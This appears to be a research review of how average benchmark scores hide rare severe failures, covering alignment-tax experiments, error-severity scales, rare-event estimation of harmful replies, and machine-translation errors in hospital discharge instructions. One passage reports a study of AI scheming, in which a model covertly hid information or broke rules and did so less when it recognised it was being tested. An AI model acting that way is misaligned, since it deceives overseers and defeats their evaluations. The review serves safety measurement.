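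Chen and colleagues give the results for each benchmark, and they write in an appendix that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged", but the abstract has the more reassuring phrase. None of the three benchmarks measures how serious a mistake is.

### A gain on every benchmark

In a 2026 experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that reward traits such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm. That model did no worse on any capability test than one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

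| Test | Usual training | With beneficial traits | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

The claim rests on separate results for each benchmark, not an average across them. The intervals rule out any loss on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro, but not a 3-point loss in instruction following. The data don't include results for individual questions or the severity of mistakes.

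The capability table shows no drawbacks from the training, but the model refused more requests afterward. In a sample of everyday conversations, the share it refused rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, or 12 more refusals per 1,000 conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this a meaningful relative increase.

### A 30-point loss on one task

None of these studies reports an equivalence test, and statistical comparisons are uncommon in general. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One exception is *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, which used an equivalence test (TOST) with a margin of 5 points to check whether three abilities survived preference training.

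The author trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, eight times with different random seeds. The author had seen only two of the eight runs, in a pilot, before fixing the analysis plan. The training used DPO with an added term that keeps the preferred answers likely. Of the 647 preference pairs, 447 favoured long analytical answers about company filings over shorter versions without the numbers and dates. The other 200 favoured calling the right software tool over the wrong one.

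Each of the three tasks had 160 questions about company filings. In the extraction task, the model had to pull a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date out of a passage. In the tool task, it had to write a command with the right tool and company. In the routing task, it had to sort a query into one of five categories by writing the category's label.

| Task | Before | After | Change in points | 90% interval across runs | 90% interval across questions | Equivalent within 5 points? |
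|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Yes |
| Tool | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

The tool task shows why the study used two intervals. The first reflects how much the result varies when someone repeats the training, and the second reflects how much it would vary with different questions. The loss stayed within 5 points in the first interval but not in the second, because the mistakes recurred on the same few questions. Five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 new errors across the eight runs.

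A reader might also miss those errors. In 35 of the 45, the model chose the right tool and wrote a valid command, but for the wrong company. The study recorded the type of each error but not its consequences, so it is unclear whether the errors mattered.

The model failed at routing in two ways. Sometimes it picked the wrong category, which became more common as training went on. Other times it invented a label in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Invented labels peaked at about 20% of answers partway through training and fell to 11% by the end. The final loss ranged from 17 to 45 points across runs, so a developer who trained the model only once could have reported either figure.

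Suppose routing were one of 20 equally weighted tasks and scores on the other 19 didn't change. The 30-point loss would lower the mean by only 1.5 points. With enough questions, the new model would pass an equivalence test on the mean with a margin of 2 points, even though it had gone from misrouting 1 query in 16 to misrouting more than 1 in 3. In a suite of only these three tasks, the same loss would contribute to an 11.4-point drop in the mean. The drop in the mean therefore depends heavily on how many unaffected tasks the suite includes.

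### A collapse that came from the scoring

The study also nearly reported a severe failure that had not happened. In the pilot, accuracy on the extraction task seemed to collapse partway through training because the scoring program required an exact match and the model had begun to write "1" instead of "Item 1". In the eight main runs, average accuracy at that stage was 61.6% with exact matching and 98.8% with a revised program that accepted equivalent answers.

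The author settled on the revised rule before the main runs, which guards against picking the rule that gives the better result. The original rule may still suit some purposes, because a program that expects "Item 1" might reject "1" even though a person would understand it. Average scores can therefore exaggerate damage as well as hide it.

The study is good evidence that preference training can concentrate its damage in one task, but it doesn't establish how much damage safety training does. Its preference data concerned financial-filing tasks, not safety or refusal. It tested one small model and adjusted only 0.034% of the parameters. Performance on the extraction task may also have held up because the questions often involved the same companies and filing sections as the training data.

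### Changed answers behind similar scores

Some answers changed even though the extraction score was stable. Across the eight runs, 22 answers went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, which leaves the net loss of 0.55 points. This is a small number of flips compared with many compressed models. Dutta and colleagues also tested their compressed models on open-ended conversation, and the models with many flips gave worse answers than the originals. At least in that study, flips were a sign of damage that accuracy scores did not show.

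Recent work on translation has the same gap. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which teams tried to shrink Gemma 3 12B, a general language model, without harming its translations. The best methods cut the model to roughly a quarter of its size on disk, and the organisers found that any change in average translation quality was within the noise of their metrics.

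Those metrics were quality estimation tools, because the human translations were not yet available. Sometimes one tool showed an improvement where the other showed a decline. For one compressed system translating Czech into German, the first tool's score improved from 56.3 to 57.0, while the second tool's error score worsened from 6.3 to 6.9.

An average from either tool is reasonable evidence that compression didn't degrade the translations in general. Both tools easily detected the collapse of several heavily pruned systems. But neither average gives the number of sentences whose meaning changed, so the results can't show whether the smaller models make more critical errors. Compression and safety training also alter models in different ways, so these studies can't show how many answers a particular safety measure will change.

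### Young's geometric account

Why would training damage one skill and spare another? Young's geometry of safety and skill directions offers one answer. Training shifts the model's internal states, and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model limits the shift to some length B. If α is the angle between the safety direction and a skill direction, and C is the change in the skill, the largest possible safety gain is

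safety gain = C × cos α + sin α × √(B² − C²)

At a right angle, cos α is 0 and the whole shift can go into safety without affecting the skill. At other angles, a developer who keeps the skill unchanged (C = 0) can gain at most B × sin α in safety. At 60 degrees, for example, that is 87% of the safety gain possible without this restriction.

The skill's tax rate, cos² α, is 0.25 whether the angle α between the skill and safety directions is 60 or 120 degrees. However, a shift of length 1 in the safety direction raises the skill by 0.5 at 60 degrees and lowers it by 0.5 at 120 degrees. At a rate of 1, safety and skill rise together if their directions are identical, and any safety gain requires a loss of skill if they are opposite. Young's interpretation of a rate of 1 describes only the second case. The rate measures how closely a skill is tied to safety, but an evaluator also needs the sign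 of cos α to know whether to expect a gain or a loss.

Young also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Small models represent many unrelated features in a limited number of dimensions, so safety and an unrelated skill may overlap by chance. If m such skills have random directions in a space of d dimensions, their combined tax rate averages about m/d. For 40 skills and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1%, and it shrinks as models grow. Other overlaps would remain at any size because the tasks are related. For example, Young suggests that persuasive and manipulative writing may depend on the same understanding of the reader.

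This fits the early finding that small models lost more than large ones. But Young says that agreement with earlier results isn't evidence for the geometry, since any theory with an adjustable degree of trade-off would fit them. A stronger test would be to measure the angles before training and check whether they predict the loss on each skill.

The theory assumes that safety and skills are straight-line directions, that training moves the model only a short way, and that the safety direction is given, even though choosing it may be the hardest part. It also describes the average shift over all inputs. If training moved half of a model's medical answers one way along a skill direction and the other half equally far the opposite way, the average shift would be zero. Young acknowledges that the analysis applies to benchmark averages, not worst cases, so even a correct version couldn't rule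 out rare severe failures.

### The case for a negative tax

The alignment tax can be negative if safety and skill can rise together. Berg, Rosenblatt and de Lucena (2024) argue in *The Case for a Negative Alignment Tax* that some alignment methods make models more useful, which would give developers a commercial reason to adopt them. RLHF is the main historical example. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

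The OpenAI experiment is newer evidence for the same view, and in some respects stronger. Both models had the same amount of training, so extra computing can't explain the gains. Refusals don't explain the safety gains either, because when the researchers compared answers to prompts that neither model had refused, the model with the new training still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The cause of the capability gains is less clear. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of beneficial traits. It showed no significant safety improvement, so rewarding beneficial traits seems to have caused the safety gains. But they left this model out of their table of capability results, so readers can't tell whether the reward or the new conversations improved the scores in science and software engineering. The confidence intervals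 also don't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training, and repeating it made a large difference in the study of company filings.

The alignment tax can be negative in one comparison, meaning performance improves, and positive in another. Users liked InstructGPT's responses, but the model got worse at translation. The OpenAI result covers only the additional tax, because the baseline had already gone through ordinary training.

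### Safety gains are averages too

Average safety scores can also hide rare severe failures. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Across 26 evaluations, the average rate of covert actions, such as hiding information or secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

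That is a thirtyfold improvement, but some of the remaining failures were serious. A rate of 0.4% means 4 covert actions in 1,000 trials, compared with 130 before training. If those 130 included 4 grave deceptions and 126 minor omissions, training could have removed all the minor omissions and none of the grave deceptions, or all the grave deceptions and all but 4 of the minor omissions. The overall rate would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires counting failures by severity. The model also often recognised that it was being tested, and this awareness reduced covert actions, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher.

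A high average gain can also hide the fact that a safety measure makes some behaviour worse. In the OpenAI experiment, scores rose by an average of 9.1 points across 53 evaluations of safety and benefit to users. They improved significantly on 30 evaluations but fell significantly on three. Jagadeesh and colleagues report those three declines, which are more informative than the average for anyone who depends on the behaviours affected.

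Two models can also have the same overall safety score and fail in different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, studied models that had picked up bad behaviour from narrow training, for example on insecure code. They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on 3,202 test items. Some models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour had very different profiles across the eight behaviours. The training in this study made models less safe, but an overall score can hide the same kind of differences after safety training.

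In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) looked for a similar effect when they steered models towards or away from a value such as security or power. They call any linked shift in a model's other values, good or bad, a "tax". When they steered two models away from power, both improved by 0.09 on the target, but their indices of linked shifts were 0.10 and 0.13. The standard deviations were 0.01 to 0.02, so this is modest evidence that equal gains can have different side effects.

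Unlike an ordinary average, some ways of combining safety scores prevent high scores on some benchmarks from offsetting a complete failure on another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's automated researchers had to raise the geometric mean of several benchmark scores. Each score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the new model had closed. If a method closes 90% of the gap on benchmarks for two kinds of deception and none of it on a benchmark for a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero.

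Each benchmark score is still an average, but the team's follow-up audit partly corrects for that. An AI judge rated each conversation from 1 to 10 by its worst behaviour, so nine harmless replies couldn't offset one dangerous reply. Averaging those ratings across conversations can still hide a rare severe failure, because if one conversation in 100 rates 10 and the rest rate 1, the mean is only 1.09.

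## Measurements of how often language models fail badly

To find out whether a change adds severe failures, an evaluator has to grade mistakes by severity and collect enough of the worst ones to measure how often they occur. Several research teams have done one of these with language models, usually to compare different models rather than two versions of the same model.

### Grading errors from 0 to 4

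*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on 10,000 factual questions from eight fields, including law, biology and finance. Other language models graded each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A correct answer gets 0, a wrong detail in an essentially correct answer gets 1, the wrong year for a major event gets 2, an answer built around a false central claim gets 3, and an invented statute or court case gets up to 4. Like most severity scales for translation errors, this scale measures how wrong an answer is, not the consequences for someone who relies on it.

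Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Here N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and the slope b measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. If b is 1, each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer. If b is 0.5, it makes them only about three times rarer, so a low slope means that a larger share of the errors are bad ones. Wang estimates the slope from the errors at or above some cutoff:

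b = 0.434 / (mean severity of those errors − cutoff + 0.25)

The 0.434 converts natural logarithms to base 10, and the 0.25 corrects for the half-point steps.

The paper's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both made errors in 58.6% of their answers. Wang concludes from their slopes, 0.655 and 1.122, that the equal error rates hid very different severity, but the paper's own counts don't support this. The table below gives each model's errors per million answers and the slope that Wang's formula produces from those counts when both models have the same cutoff.

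| Severity at or above | DeepSeek-V3.2 errors | Ministral-14B errors | DeepSeek slope from this cutoff | Ministral slope from this cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 | – | – |

DeepSeek and Ministral each made 17 errors with a severity of 3 or more in about 4,000 answers. Ministral made more errors at every other level in the table, although its steeper slope was supposed to mean that its mistakes were milder. The published slopes differ so much because Wang's software picks a separate cutoff for each model. In the full results, the cutoffs were 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral. The gap mostly disappears when both models have the same cutoff. The largest remaining difference in slope, at a cutoff of 2.5, is based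 on 44 errors for one model and 73 for the other, and could easily be due to chance.

Another pair of models in the same paper is a much clearer example. Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B had similar error rates, 55.8% and 56.4%, but in roughly 9,600 answers each, Gemma made 371 errors with a severity of 3 or more and Mistral made 41. Their slopes, both measured from a cutoff of 3, have overlapping confidence intervals, so the slopes don't show this ninefold difference. The comparison still needs some caution, because one of the two judges often failed to return a score for the smaller models, and Gemma's error rate was only 38.7% on an earlier set of 4,000 questions.

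The judges are a weakness throughout. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of judges agreed at 0.374, and the average of two judges had a reliability of 0.545. A person who checked 340 answers that the judges had graded 2 found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges caught every answer that a human rater graded 3 or above, but the published rates imply that there were only two such answers and that the judges also raised seven false alarms.

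Wang also ran a better study, in which three people graded 519 answers from 15 of the models. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.85. But this study can't support the paper's claim that, among the 210 pairs of models, 85 have similar error rates but clearly different slopes "on human-consensus scoring", compared with 31 pairs when the judges' scores are used. Fifteen models form only 105 pairs, and the raters saw only about 35 answers from each model. With so few answers, Wang's formula for the margin of error implies that two slopes near 1 would have to differ by about 0.7 to be reliably distinguished, but the slopes from human grades ranged only from 0.72 to 1.27.

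The paper attributes its extra precision to human-consensus scores for 186,521 answers, but the appendix it cites contains only judge results. The only figure with supporting evidence is therefore 31 pairs, but it is unstable. Different ways of combining the two judges' scores give from 7 to 58 pairs, and a fixed cutoff of 3 gives two.

Wang's paper lists pass marks set in advance and reports which ones the results missed. The ranking of models by slope was supposed to have a correlation above 0.85 with the ranking on a coarser severity scale, but the correlation was 0.43 with seven grades and 0.16 with five. Wang also predicted the number of severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones, and the prediction was far too low for 17 of the 21 models.

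Whether larger models look better or worse depends on the cutoff. With a separate cutoff for each model, larger models tend to have lower slopes (a correlation of −0.56), which suggests that more of their errors are severe. With a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, larger models tend to have higher slopes (a correlation of +0.84). Wang argues that both results are real and describe different parts of the distribution. Error counts are easier to interpret. Two of the smallest models made between 50,000 and 65,000 errors of severity 3 or more per million answers, while two of the largest made about 3,000.

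### Harm in medical answers

Medical benchmarks come closer to measuring consequences. *WHBench* (2026) scores answers to questions about women's health and separately records how many contain unsafe advice or leave out something that safety requires. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 67.1 and GPT-5.4 averaged 66.8, well within the margin of error. Yet 27.0% of Sonnet's answers had one of these safety problems, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. The percentages are consistent with 141 answers per model (47 questions asked three times), which would mean 38 harmful answers from Sonnet and 67 from GPT-5.4. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the three answers to each question aren't independent.

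Newer versions have since replaced both models, but the comparison remains the clearest evidence that models with similar average scores can have very different rates of harm. It is weaker evidence about severe failures. *WHBench* marks each kind of harm only as present or absent, and a quarter of a good model's answers fail its criteria, so the criteria must catch many problems that are not severe.

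*IatroBench* (2026) grades the harm from leaving out advice that a patient needs, which safety measures are especially likely to cause, on a scale from 0 to 4 (worst). On nine scenarios about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 had a better mean score (1.8) than Llama 4 (2.2). But GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 on one scenario and averaged 3.2 over five answers to another, while Llama 4 never went above 3.0. The 4.0 comes from a single answer, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

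Benchmarks like these depend on doctors' judgement, and the more recent ones use a lot of it. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 29 physicians made 12,747 judgements about whether actions would help or harm the patient, across 100 clinical cases and 1,000 altered versions of them. The paper warns that high accuracy can be a hazard, because doctors who are used to good answers may stop checking for errors.

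In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), doctors graded 246 harmful recommendations on the World Health Organization's scale, which runs from no harm to death. Unlike Wang's scale, it defines severity by what happens to the patient. "Severe" harm can mean, for example, that the patient needs a life-saving intervention or loses a bodily function for a long time. The researchers had planted these recommendations in the prompts, so a model that repeats one has made an error of known severity.

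### Asking the same question again

In most benchmarks, a model answers each question once. Language models generate text partly at random, so an average of 97% could come from a model that always fails the same 3% of questions or from one that fails every question 3% of the time. Someone who asked the second model the same question 20 times would have a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

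*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

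These figures overstate how often good models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions where a failure would look absurd, but an absurd mistake such as miscounting mugs rarely harms anyone. The gap between single-try success and consistent success is still informative, because developers who report only single-try results would not see it.

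*EarthRecord* (2026), which tests how well AI agents answer questions about satellite images, shows how two models with the same average score can differ. Each model attempted 226 questions three times.

| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right | Average over all tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 164 | 36 | 26 | 80.8% |

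Gemini 3 Flash gave mixed results on twice as many questions as GPT-6 Astra, which had more questions that it never got right. Which pattern is worse depends on how the answers are used. Somebody who asks twice and compares the answers may notice inconsistency but won't notice a repeated mistake. An automated process that acts on the first answer will detect neither.

Some evaluators report the worst of several runs alongside the mean. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an AI agent's lowest score, its average score over the worst fifth of runs (CVaR), and the share of runs that score at least 0.9. The lowest score is easy to understand, but it depends on the number of runs. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing disastrously on each run, a test of five runs will include such a failure about 5% of the time, and a test of 100 runs about 63% of the time. Two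 systems' lowest scores are therefore comparable only if both systems had the same number of runs.

### Estimating failures too rare to wait for

The simplest way to find still rarer failures is to sample each prompt many times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average accurately, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554 when each prompt was answered 150 times.

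The researchers then tested whether an evaluator could predict which prompts had hidden failures. They trained a program on the five-answer results to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of that ranking contained 25% of the failures that later appeared, so an evaluator with limited resources can find more failures by sampling prompts that resemble known ones. However, the evaluator can't estimate the overall failure rate from that sample without correcting for how the prompts were chosen.

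Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply, and with 74.0% of them at least once across the 10,000 replies. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Sampling each prompt this many times requires a very accurate program to label the replies. If the program wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a prompt that produces only harmless replies still has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 tries. Some of the newly found failures in both studies may therefore be labelling errors. In the study by Broadwater and Broadwater, a human rater agreed with the automatic labels on only 80% of 200 answers.

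#### Importance sampling

Instead of waiting for a rare reply, Angell and colleagues make it common and then correct for having done so. They add a vector to the model's internal states that steers it towards harmful replies, generate replies from this unsafe version, and weight each one by how much less likely the real model was to write it:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here k is the number of replies, h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of that reply under the real model and the unsafe one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe model are harmful, and each harmful reply was 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe model as under the real one. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the real model is then 200/1,000 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Finding a few such failures by sampling the real model directly would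 take tens of thousands of replies.

In the paper's tests, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, and the unsafe version has to produce the same kinds of harmful reply as the real model. If the unsafe version rarely produces one of those kinds, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The tests covered models that don't reason at length before answering, in exchanges of a single question and reply.

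The method has also been checked over a narrower range of failure rates than it has been used to estimate. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful reply. Those requests tend to have the rarest failures, for which the method would be most useful. The paper nevertheless lists estimates as low as 5 in a trillion. Such a figure may be right, but 10,000 harmless replies can establish only that a rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

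*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids the second model. It generates many replies at once, pauses them at intervals, and uses the model's internal states to group them by how likely they seem to end badly. It then copies replies in sparse groups that seem likely to fail and drops some from crowded groups. Each reply has a weight, which is its share of the probability, and its copies split that weight. If a reply with a weight of 1% becomes ten copies, each copy gets 0.1%. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the replies that end in failure.

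Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average no matter how the program groups the replies, so researchers can safely reuse the same replies under a new definition of failure. The estimate from a single run can still be wrong, and poor grouping makes large errors more likely. The approach comes from physics, as do those in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). The method in the second paper searches among a model's internal states because text can't change in small, continuous steps.

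#### From one prompt to many

A model's failure rate on one prompt is a poor guide to how often it will fail for its users, because they phrase the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes in 25 ways. Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful replies was about 1 in a million for the original request and 19% for the most effective rewording.

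*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of test prompts to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a bad behaviour. It measures each test prompt's probability of producing the behaviour, then fits a line to a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities. The method is based on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

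For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, an exponent of about −2.7, which is a probability of about 1 in 500. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have produced no failures.

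The method depends on future prompts resembling the test prompts, which they won't if attackers adapt or people find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues checked it on prompt sets up to about a thousand times as large as the test set. For dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of how risky the riskiest prompt would be were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts this accurate can warn a developer of a problem nobody has seen yet, but they are far too rough to show whether a safety measure has doubled a failure rate.

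Eshra and colleagues, whose estimates depended heavily on the choice of prompts, work towards a rare failure in stages. They start with 1,000 artificial prompts, keep the 100 that produce the most extreme replies, make variations of these that are at least as extreme, and repeat. Each stage contributes a factor of one tenth. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, three such stages led to a set in which 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the estimated rate was

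0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

The procedure took 3,700 evaluations, whereas the same number of direct samples would have contained about one such reply. Unlike importance sampling, the procedure needs no access to the model's internals. However, the study measured only excessive length and repetition, which waste computing time but seldom hurt anyone. Its prompts were strings of tokens chosen by a formula, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are not rates for ordinary use and that they vouch for the accuracy only in the range where they also sampled directly.

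### The missing before-and-after study

Neither these studies nor the safety training experiments described earlier graded the severity of a model's mistakes before and after a safety measure. That comparison is the evidence most needed to test claims that safety measures barely reduce a model's quality, because a difference between two companies' models can't show how one company's filter affected its own model.

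The closest studies do not measure whether safety measures make dangerous mistakes in ordinary help more common. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's audit rated conversations by their worst behaviour, but it looked for failures of alignment rather than dangerous mistakes. Most methods for estimating rare failures count how often a model wrongly obeys harmful requests, which is the problem that safety measures are meant to solve. Angell and colleagues come closer by estimating how often models make up facts or flatter users in response to harmless questions, but they use only 20 questions for each failure and do not compare versions of a model. Eshra and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement after a developer has tried to fix a failure, but leave that for later work.

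A developer could study common harms without much difficulty by asking a model the questions from *WHBench* with and without a safety filter. If the starting harm rate were 27%, 141 independent answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 15 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 27% to 30% would take about 3,500 independent answers from each version. Harms as rare as 1 in 10,000 would again require hundreds of thousands of answers.

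Both versions would also need the same checking. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) compared DeepSeek and Qwen models on mathematics problems, and an automatic scorer put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind. A panel of three AI judges then rechecked 70 of DeepSeek's answers and 24 of Qwen's that the scorer had not accepted, which gave DeepSeek more chances to regain points. After the recheck, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. A developer who looked harder for reasons to excuse the new version's failures than the old version's could hide an increase in severe failures in the same way.

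## Observations of systems in use

Hospitals and AI companies can examine what systems do with text from real patients and customers, whereas laboratory tests use questions that researchers chose. The best evidence from hospitals concerns discharge instructions, the notes that tell patients which medicines to take at home and when to come back. AI companies publish figures on how often their safety filters block requests. Both sources contain large differences between groups of users that an overall average would hide.

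### Google Translate in the emergency department

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) used Google Translate on 100 sets of instructions, 647 sentences in all, that emergency doctors had typed for individual patients. Bilingual translators then translated the results back into English. Clinicians rated 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones as accurate, but judged that 15 Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese ones (8%) could cause clinically significant harm.

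One doctor told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they could talk to their kidney specialist. Doctors use "hold" to mean "stop taking", but in the Chinese version the instruction was to keep taking the medicine, and in the Spanish version it was to keep the medicine. Clinicians rated both errors as life-threatening.

The harmful errors were most common in sentences about medication, where they mattered most. Of these sentences, 6% of the Spanish translations and 16% of the Chinese ones were potentially harmful, while none of the translated greetings were. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the English also made harm more likely. When a sentence contained one, 9% of the Spanish translations and 25% of the Chinese ones were potentially harmful. An English reader would understand that a "low back stain" is a strain, but the software translated the word as typed. A test set of carefully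 edited sentences would miss these errors.

Each patient receives a set of instructions, averaging about six and a half sentences, so the risk per patient is higher than the risk per sentence. If harmful errors were spread randomly across sentences, about 14% of Spanish-speaking patients and 41% of Chinese-speaking patients would receive at least one. Fewer patients would be affected if the errors clustered in the same sets.

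The university's press release made the results look safer than they were. In it, Kurtzman said that 2% of the inaccurate Spanish translations and 8% of the inaccurate Chinese ones were potentially harmful. Those figures were shares of all sentences. Among the inaccurate translations, the shares were 28% for Spanish and 40% for Chinese.

*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) extended earlier testing to five more languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers from outside health care each read 20 common instructions translated into their native language and explained what they meant. Google Translate kept the meaning in 94% of cases for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 83% for Korean, 82% for Chinese, 78% for Vietnamese, 68% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Only two volunteers spoke Armenian, so its 95% interval runs from 38%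 to 71%.

Across all languages, the translations averaged between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5 for fluency, completeness, meaning and clinical severity, even though 70 of the 400 had lost their meaning. Taira and colleagues did not report what share of the translations could cause harm, but their examples suggest that the most absurd errors aren't always the most dangerous. One Armenian translation told the patient to take an "anti-tank missile" instead of ibuprofen for pain, an instruction most patients would question. A Chinese translation replaced the blood thinner Coumadin with "soybean", so a patient whose Coumadin level was too high would read a warning to stop taking soybean and might keep taking the drug.

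### Newer tools on the same task

*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) compared Google Translate with ChatGPT-4 on emergency instructions in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both tools translated at least 90% of Spanish and Chinese sentences accurately but did worse in Russian. ChatGPT-4 was generally more accurate, and the potential for clinical harm was at most 6%.

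In a 2024 study led by Ryan Brewster, professionals, ChatGPT and Google Translate translated 20 standard instructions for children's conditions. Both tools did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. But in Haitian Creole, the rate of clinically significant errors was 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for the professionals, according to *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* (Gotkine, 2024).

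A later study, *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o with professional translators on 20 real texts from a children's hospital. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated translations into six languages on a scale from 1 to 5. In Bengali, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for overall quality and the professionals 3.5. In Armenian, GPT-4o averaged 2.4 and the professionals 3.6. When a professional corrected GPT-4o's Armenian drafts, the average rose to 3.9. Across all six languages, correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, and translating from scratch took 16.8. The main results are mean ratings, so they can't show how many translations were dangerous.

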